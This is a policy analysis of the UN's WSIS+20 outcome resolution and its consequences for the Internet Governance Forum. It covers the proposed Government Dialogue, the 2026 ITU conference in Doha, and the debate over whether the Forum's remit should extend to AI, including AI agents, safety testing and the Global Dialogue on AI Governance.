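Each side lost a sentence it cared about. The G77 had put brackets around the rejection of state-controlled architectures, and separately around "state-controlled". A government that filters or tightly licenses its national network could easily read that phrase as criticism of itself. The EU and Switzerland had left the rejection in. The drafts do not show who got it removed, but the deletion matches the G77's brackets. The deletion has little practical effect, because the resolution still calls for an open and interoperable Internet, promises cooperation against fragmentation, and asks states to refrain from shutdowns.

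The G77 lost more in this part of the text. The section on Internet governance leaves out the group's paragraph on the sovereign right to set national rules and its complaint that enhanced cooperation had been blocked. Negotiators also removed "multilateral" from the description of Internet governance. The new sentence is almost identical to one Switzerland had proposed. The EU traced the same idea to the Global Digital Compact, and governments found it hard to reject because they had adopted the Compact only a year earlier.

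The NETmundial+10 guidelines, which came from a conference in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024, describe how to run a multistakeholder process. Switzerland wanted to welcome them as "an important benchmark". The EU wanted to reaffirm them as guidelines for collaboration, consensus-building and decision-making. The Assembly only took note of them, which commits nobody to using them, and left out "decision-making". Kleinwächter still considers this a small but important step, because the guidelines provide a standard for judging whether a process is as open as its organisers claim. Anyone who doubts the openness of the new dialogue among governments could use them to assess it.

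### What paragraph 101 allows

In paragraph 101, the Assembly calls on the Forum to improve its working methods and broaden participation from developing countries and underrepresented communities. It asks the Forum to do this by "working on establishing and facilitating" the dialogue. Kleinwächter finds this language partly confusing, but it is easier to interpret when applied to particular designs.

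A negotiating track for governments does not fit the Assembly's request for a dialogue, which need not produce an agreed text. The Assembly also wanted all stakeholders to participate, which rules out closed meetings. Because the paragraph does not define "participation", a government could still propose open negotiations in which others may speak but only states approve the result. It would have to reconcile this with paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, which made the Forum a neutral and non-binding process, and with paragraph 102 of the resolution, which keeps it as a platform for dialogue among all stakeholders.

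A ministerial day before the main meeting is allowed if other participants can contribute. Ministers reading statements to an audience of engineers and campaigners would barely count as participation, and a private ministerial lunch would not count. A ministerial day might also miss the paragraph's purpose, because it attracts senior politicians, while broader participation depends more on officials who stay for the whole meeting and return the next year.

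A session that governments plan and anyone may join fits the wording best. Governments would choose the questions and speak to one another, and other participants could respond. But the paragraph does not specify who chairs the session, who speaks first or whether anyone writes a summary. Letting governments set the agenda would give them a privilege no other group has, though a modest one if the MAG still approves the programme.

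### The Government Dialogue in 2026

In their report for the IGF, the experts whom DESA gathered in April proposed building a "Government Dialogue" from the existing high-level sessions and the ministerial events that host countries organise on "Day 0", before the formal opening. Governments would advise on what they needed, including training, and the dialogue would stay within the multistakeholder programme rather than become a separate track. The experts recommended following the example of a Lillestrøm meeting between governments and companies, which Norway had planned with the participants.

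Officials had taken similar positions at the webinar on 2 April, according to Cassa and Esterhuysen. Craig Stanley-Adamson, the UK's head of global Internet governance, did not want the dialogue to create silos. Isabelle Lois of the Swiss government saw a chance to create a dedicated space for governments unfamiliar with the Forum, without returning to an intergovernmental track. Juan Fernández of the Cuban government placed more emphasis on formal links with international organisations, so that decision-makers would use the Forum's work on subjects such as cybersecurity. Such links would come closer to addressing the G77's complaint about results, and the Forum could establish them without giving governments new privileges.

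The two authors think the G77's request needs "a substantive response, not just an additional slot" in the annual programme. The experts' advice is rather thin by that standard. Adapting existing sessions avoids a dispute over a new track, but governments that found those sessions unhelpful may not notice the difference. The experts also recommended addressing the costs of travel, interpretation and poor connectivity, which probably keep more officials away than the format does.

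The MAG discussed the idea in Nairobi from 24 to 26 June, six months after the Assembly had asked for a dialogue. The summary in the Internet Governance Forum's *First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting* (2026) records "strong support" for a Government Dialogue at the December meeting, fully embedded in the multistakeholder model. Participants stressed that it should have clear objectives, which had yet to be defined, and should not duplicate the existing high-level events.

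### The ITU conference in Doha

Governments that want to negotiate Internet policy without giving other groups an equal say can also turn to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which member states make the decisions. The ITU already works on Internet policy, and in March it reported on its activities under five standing resolutions (ITU, 2026). Its highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. A central question in the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) was whether governments at the conference would respect the Assembly's reaffirmation of the multistakeholder model or use the meeting to expand the ITU's authority.

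CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* describes competing regional amendments awaiting delegates to the ITU conference. Other proposals concerned the security of the domain name system and the economics of connecting networks. Some governments wanted to reopen negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty whose Internet-related provisions had divided them in 2012, while others wanted to stop reviewing it. The Internet Society opposed new treaty talks and the ITU taking on work that multistakeholder bodies already do, such as managing Internet identifiers.

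According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. They agreed to cooperate on the resilience of submarine cables and other networks, make access more affordable and develop technical standards for AI. The ITU's closing announcement does not include the outcome of the proposals on Internet governance. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November but restricted access to authorised users, so most people preparing for Nairobi could not check whether governments had given the ITU a larger role.

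## Whether the Forum should take on artificial intelligence

Governments also left open what the Forum may discuss. It could cover only the Internet, all digital technology, or any issue its participants consider new and important. The choice matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), because some AI questions are clearly about the Internet and others have almost nothing to do with it.

### A wide or a narrow scope

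Supporters of a wide scope can cite the Tunis definition, which covers how people use the Internet as well as how it works, and paragraph 72, which makes identifying emerging issues part of the Forum's mandate. In the mailing-list exchange that began with *Thoughts on WSIS+20 elements paper*, Drake pointed out that the Forum had discussed privacy, digital trade, intellectual property and social media on this basis for twenty years. Mark Datysgeld, another participant, wrote that many recent sessions concerned AI, and "not even particularly its direct impact on the Internet". He argued that anyone who objected to this would have to scale the Forum down.

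Datysgeld's description is probably right, but a critic could argue from it that if many sessions have little to do with the Internet, the Forum may already have lost its focus. The IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) lists "information overload and lack of synthesis" among the Forum's weaknesses, and a broader subject would make both worse.

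A wide scope also risks duplicating other UN work. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), by DENIC, the registry for German domain names, shows how crowded the field is. Between July and September alone, the UN calendar included the first meeting of a new mechanism on cyber security, the last session of an expert group on autonomous weapons, and a Human Rights Council discussion of new digital technologies. Small delegations cannot follow all of these, let alone a second debate on each subject at the IGF.

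Critics also worry that AI will crowd out work on the Internet's own problems. The Leadership Panel names several that remain unsolved, including shutdowns, blocked sites and routes, and the strain of rising demand on submarine cables. The Forum has shown little sign of neglecting such problems so far. In late 2025 it published reports on preventing the Internet from fragmenting and on protecting its core resources in wars and crises.

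### The proposal for a new name

In June 2025 Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government sent the mailing list a discussion paper, *Non paper on WSIS plus* (2025), which proposed renaming the IGF the Digital Governance Forum or the Digital Cooperation Forum. According to the paper, the Forum's mandate already covered all aspects of digital governance, so governments could change the name without reopening the Tunis Agenda. Cancio said the public now understands "Internet governance" more narrowly than the Tunis definition, and he thought this misunderstanding encouraged demands for new bodies on digital governance.

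Drake replied that the Forum could explain the term on its website. He asked which subjects it could discuss only under a new name, and offered radio spectrum, plug standards for electric cars and the use of AI in molecular research as possible examples. He wrote that many, but not all, questions about AI and data already fitted the definition. Alejandro Pisanty thought the new name would in practice change the Forum's scope and purpose. He feared it would weaken the engineers, who tell everyone else what is technically possible.

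Paul Blaker, then the UK government's head of Internet governance, raised the more practical objection that people who work on other digital issues would not necessarily accept a "DGF" as their main forum, so the Forum could lose legitimacy by trying to cover everything. Concettina Cassa, who later co-wrote *Beyond permanence*, disagreed and thought the name had to change because it made the Forum's work so hard to explain. Kleinwächter proposed keeping "IGF" and adding the subtitle "Global Forum on Digital Policies".

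Most people who replied opposed a new name. They were specialists in Internet governance, who are the least likely to misunderstand the term, so their opinions are weak evidence for or against Cancio's point. Blaker's objection is stronger because a new name cannot by itself bring in AI researchers or regulators who already have other places to meet. Neither the Zero Draft nor the resolution included the idea.

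### Proposals during the review

Few contributors asked for the Forum to have a formal role in AI. The same Swiss paper made the boldest proposal, suggesting that the IGF could carry out the Global Dialogue on AI Governance "in full or in part", so that the UN would not need to organise a new meeting. The Global Digital Compact had called for this Dialogue between governments and others. It had also called for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence on the technology's risks and opportunities.

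*Swiss language proposals for zero draft* (2025), sent to the co-facilitators in July, was more cautious. In its paragraphs on AI, Switzerland looked forward to both new bodies and asked the UN agencies responsible for the Summit's action lines to include AI in their work plans. For the IGF, it proposed only a broader description, as the primary multistakeholder platform for Internet governance issues, "including emerging digital public policy issues".

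The Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS adopted the same phrase in its *Input to the Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document*. The coalition feared that the Zero Draft could unintentionally narrow the Forum's mandate and cut the Forum off from wider technology policy. It also wanted states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. APC asked for an integrated approach that recognised the continuity between Internet policy and the governance of data and AI.

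The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees how engineers make Internet standards, was more concerned with who would govern AI. Its letter *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025) objected that the Elements Paper left AI mainly to governments. The IAB argued that engineers, academics and civil society should take part too, because new applications appear faster than anyone can fully assess them. It believed that Internet, data and AI governance overlapped strongly and that the IGF already dealt with all three. The IAB asked for a permanent Forum but proposed no new AI task for it.

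In July the IGF Leadership Panel suggested that the Forum help evaluate how countries carry out the Compact, using national and regional forums and the Internet Society's chapters. The Panel's paper on the Forum's future mentioned AI only as a tool for making the Forum's documents easier to use. In its report to the Secretary-General, the Panel proposed using national and regional forums as hubs for discussing AI governance, which would issue calls for papers, hold consultations and bring local views into global debates. The Forum posted that report on 30 December, after governments had adopted the resolution.

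The UN General Assembly gave the Forum the higher status that advocates of a wider description wanted, but did not clearly enlarge its subject. Paragraph 96 of the Assembly's resolution calls the Forum the "primary" platform for "Internet governance issues, including emerging issues", and does not include the words "digital public policy".

### The AI paragraphs

The table compares the section on AI in UN DESA's Zero Draft with the one in the resolution.

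| Subject | Zero Draft | Resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI | Para. 97: notes its growing impact and concerns about jobs, the environment, human rights and information | No equivalent in this section |
| The Compact's approach to AI governance | Para. 98: "reaffirm" | Para. 84: "note" |
| Capacity-building | Para. 99: use the UN's existing resources | Para. 85: adds international partnerships and access to open models, training data and computing power |
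| Research programme and fellowship for officials | Paras. 100–101: the Secretary-General is to set up both | Para. 86: an inter-agency group is to map existing work and fill gaps, including through both |
| Scientific Panel | Para. 102: "welcome" | Para. 87: "note" |
| Global Dialogue | Para. 102: "welcome" | Para. 87: "welcome" |

Neither version gives the IGF a task. The resolution assigns capacity-building to the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which was to report to the first Global Dialogue. This is reasonable, since the Forum has a small secretariat and does not run large training programmes. But the Assembly could have asked the Forum to contribute, because the fellowship in the Zero Draft was meant to help officials take part in global AI governance, and the Forum has long experience of helping newcomers from developing countries join international discussions.

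The wording on the Scientific Panel was weakened from "welcome" to "note". This suited the United States, although it is not clear who asked for the change. The United States had included the Panel in its objection to international governance of the Internet, which is a strange reason to oppose it, since the Panel assesses evidence and does not govern. In doing so, the United States also treated AI as part of Internet governance, much as supporters of an IGF with a broad remit do. The final sentence looks like a hurried compromise because it repeats itself, with states noting "the establishment" of "the work that is under way to establish" the Panel.

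The Forum's best opportunities are in other parts of the resolution. Paragraph 102 calls for more engagement by developing countries in discussions "on Internet governance and emerging technologies". It supports a wider scope than paragraph 96 because it lists emerging technologies alongside Internet governance, whereas paragraph 96 treats emerging issues as part of Internet governance. The Zero Draft's paragraphs on the IGF did not mention emerging technologies. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* notes that the first revision added an invitation to engage developing countries more in the Forum's discussions.

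Paragraph 125 may be more useful in practice. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and will draw on contributions from the IGF, among others. Since the Compact called for both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the Forum could use its contribution to tell governments how well the two are working. The advice would not be binding, but it would reach governments at a meeting where they can change these arrangements.

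### AI agents and safety testing

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as booking travel, by using websites and other online services. The Leadership Panel thinks agents could make the Internet easier to use for people who are blind, deaf or illiterate, because agents can respond to requests in ordinary language. It also sees a growing need for reliable digital identity, so that nobody can act in another person's name without permission.

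Websites would need a way to check whether an agent has its user's authority. Engineers might need a common standard for this, and governments would have to decide who pays when an agent buys something without permission. These questions affect how the Internet develops and how people use it, so they fall within even a narrow reading of the Tunis definition. The Forum is also a sensible place to discuss them, since network engineers, companies, regulators and disability groups already attend.

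Safety testing of a model before its release is a harder case. A developer can test whether a model gives dangerous instructions or deceives its users without connecting it to the Internet. A forum limited to the Internet would have no reason to discuss such testing, except perhaps tests of whether a model can attack computer networks. A forum for all digital technology would cover all safety testing. If the criterion is whether an issue is "emerging", paragraph 96 would exclude most safety testing and paragraph 102 would probably allow it.

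The Forum would also have less to offer here because it has no access to unreleased models and no technical staff to examine them. Other bodies are already working on the problem. According to IISD (2026), the Scientific Panel warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that participants in that summer's meetings generally agreed that AI needs independent evaluation beyond what government safety institutes provide, and that they wanted more data on how AI performs in real use.

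National and regional forums could collect data on how released models work in local languages or public services, which a laboratory may never test. But they are poorly placed to judge whether a company should release a model. The Forum can discuss who should have access to test results and whose risks the tests do not cover, while leaving the tests themselves to specialists.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

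The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations outside government. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains that the Dialogue ran alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and that the Dialogue's co-chairs invited governments and other stakeholders to help lead the thematic discussions.

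Participants discussed human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, but much of the summary concerns inequality between countries. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI, not just access to it. Gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can benefit.

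The IGF was assigned no part in any of this, and CADE's account of the summary does not mention the Forum. The Assembly had said that the Dialogue would take place on the margins of existing UN meetings, and the IGF's annual meeting would also fit that description. But the second session will be in New York in May 2027.

The Dialogue weakens the argument that the UN needs the IGF to discuss AI with people outside government. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and all relevant stakeholders, which is close to how the IGF describes itself. The Forum's remaining advantage is its network of national and regional forums, which meet throughout the year and in countries that may send only a minister to Geneva. Cassa and Esterhuysen propose that the IGF invite the Dialogue to use it for wider consultation, and that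 the MAG and secretariat maintain contacts with the new AI bodies. This is more realistic than the earlier Swiss idea of replacing the Dialogue. The IGF's Nairobi meeting comes five months before the Dialogue's next session.

### Policy labs and yearly recommendations

To influence those bodies, the Forum would need to produce documents they want to read. Cassa and Esterhuysen describe its "Messages" as an overnight selection of extracts from what workshop organisers submit. They think the Messages are good at telling the public what people discussed, but that the process for producing them would not withstand scrutiny in other international forums.

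At the April 2026 webinar, Jordan Carter of Australia's .au domain proposed an optional process for making recommendations on one or two topics a year. National and regional forums and the groups that work between meetings would contribute material, which the MAG and secretariat would combine into short briefs on the policy options and their trade-offs. Carter also suggested a trial session in 2026 on a single question, such as age limits for social media. The two authors support the plan and add that the briefs need not claim consensus. That would avoid most of the line-by-line bargaining that the Forum's supporters fear, though whoever writes the briefs would still have considerable influence.

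The experts who met in New York two weeks later proposed "policy labs". The IGF's report describes them as light, flexible groups that would examine a new issue quickly and produce concise findings with options for follow-up. The labs could study the risks that emerging technologies pose to the Internet and its resilience, so AI agents would be an obvious subject. The experts suggested a one-year trial and preferred adapting existing groups to creating permanent new ones.

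Labs suit AI better than a yearly cycle does, because a brief that takes twelve months to write may be out of date when it appears. But they could also add another format to a Forum whose experts want fewer and clearer ones. Carter's proposal would force the Forum to limit itself to a few subjects, which it has usually avoided. The webinar's participants wanted to keep the broad scope while concentrating more on critical issues. Lea Kaspar of Global Partners Digital suggested connecting subjects such as AI, cybersecurity and civic space, while Theresa Swinehart of ICANN wanted much of the programme to examine one area of society, such as education or healthcare. Both ideas would include AI as part of a problem that people outside the field recognise.

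### AI in the Nairobi programme

AI is already a regular part of the work leading up to the Nairobi meeting. The Forum's website lists four current policy networks, on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity, open digital infrastructure and digital inclusion. The network on Internet fragmentation, which reported in November 2025, is no longer listed, although the infrastructure network may cover some of the same issues.

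The Forum has no rule on how much of its programme AI may take up. The number of AI sessions depends on what people propose and what the MAG accepts, so the MAG will in effect decide the scope each year until governments or the Forum itself define it more clearly.
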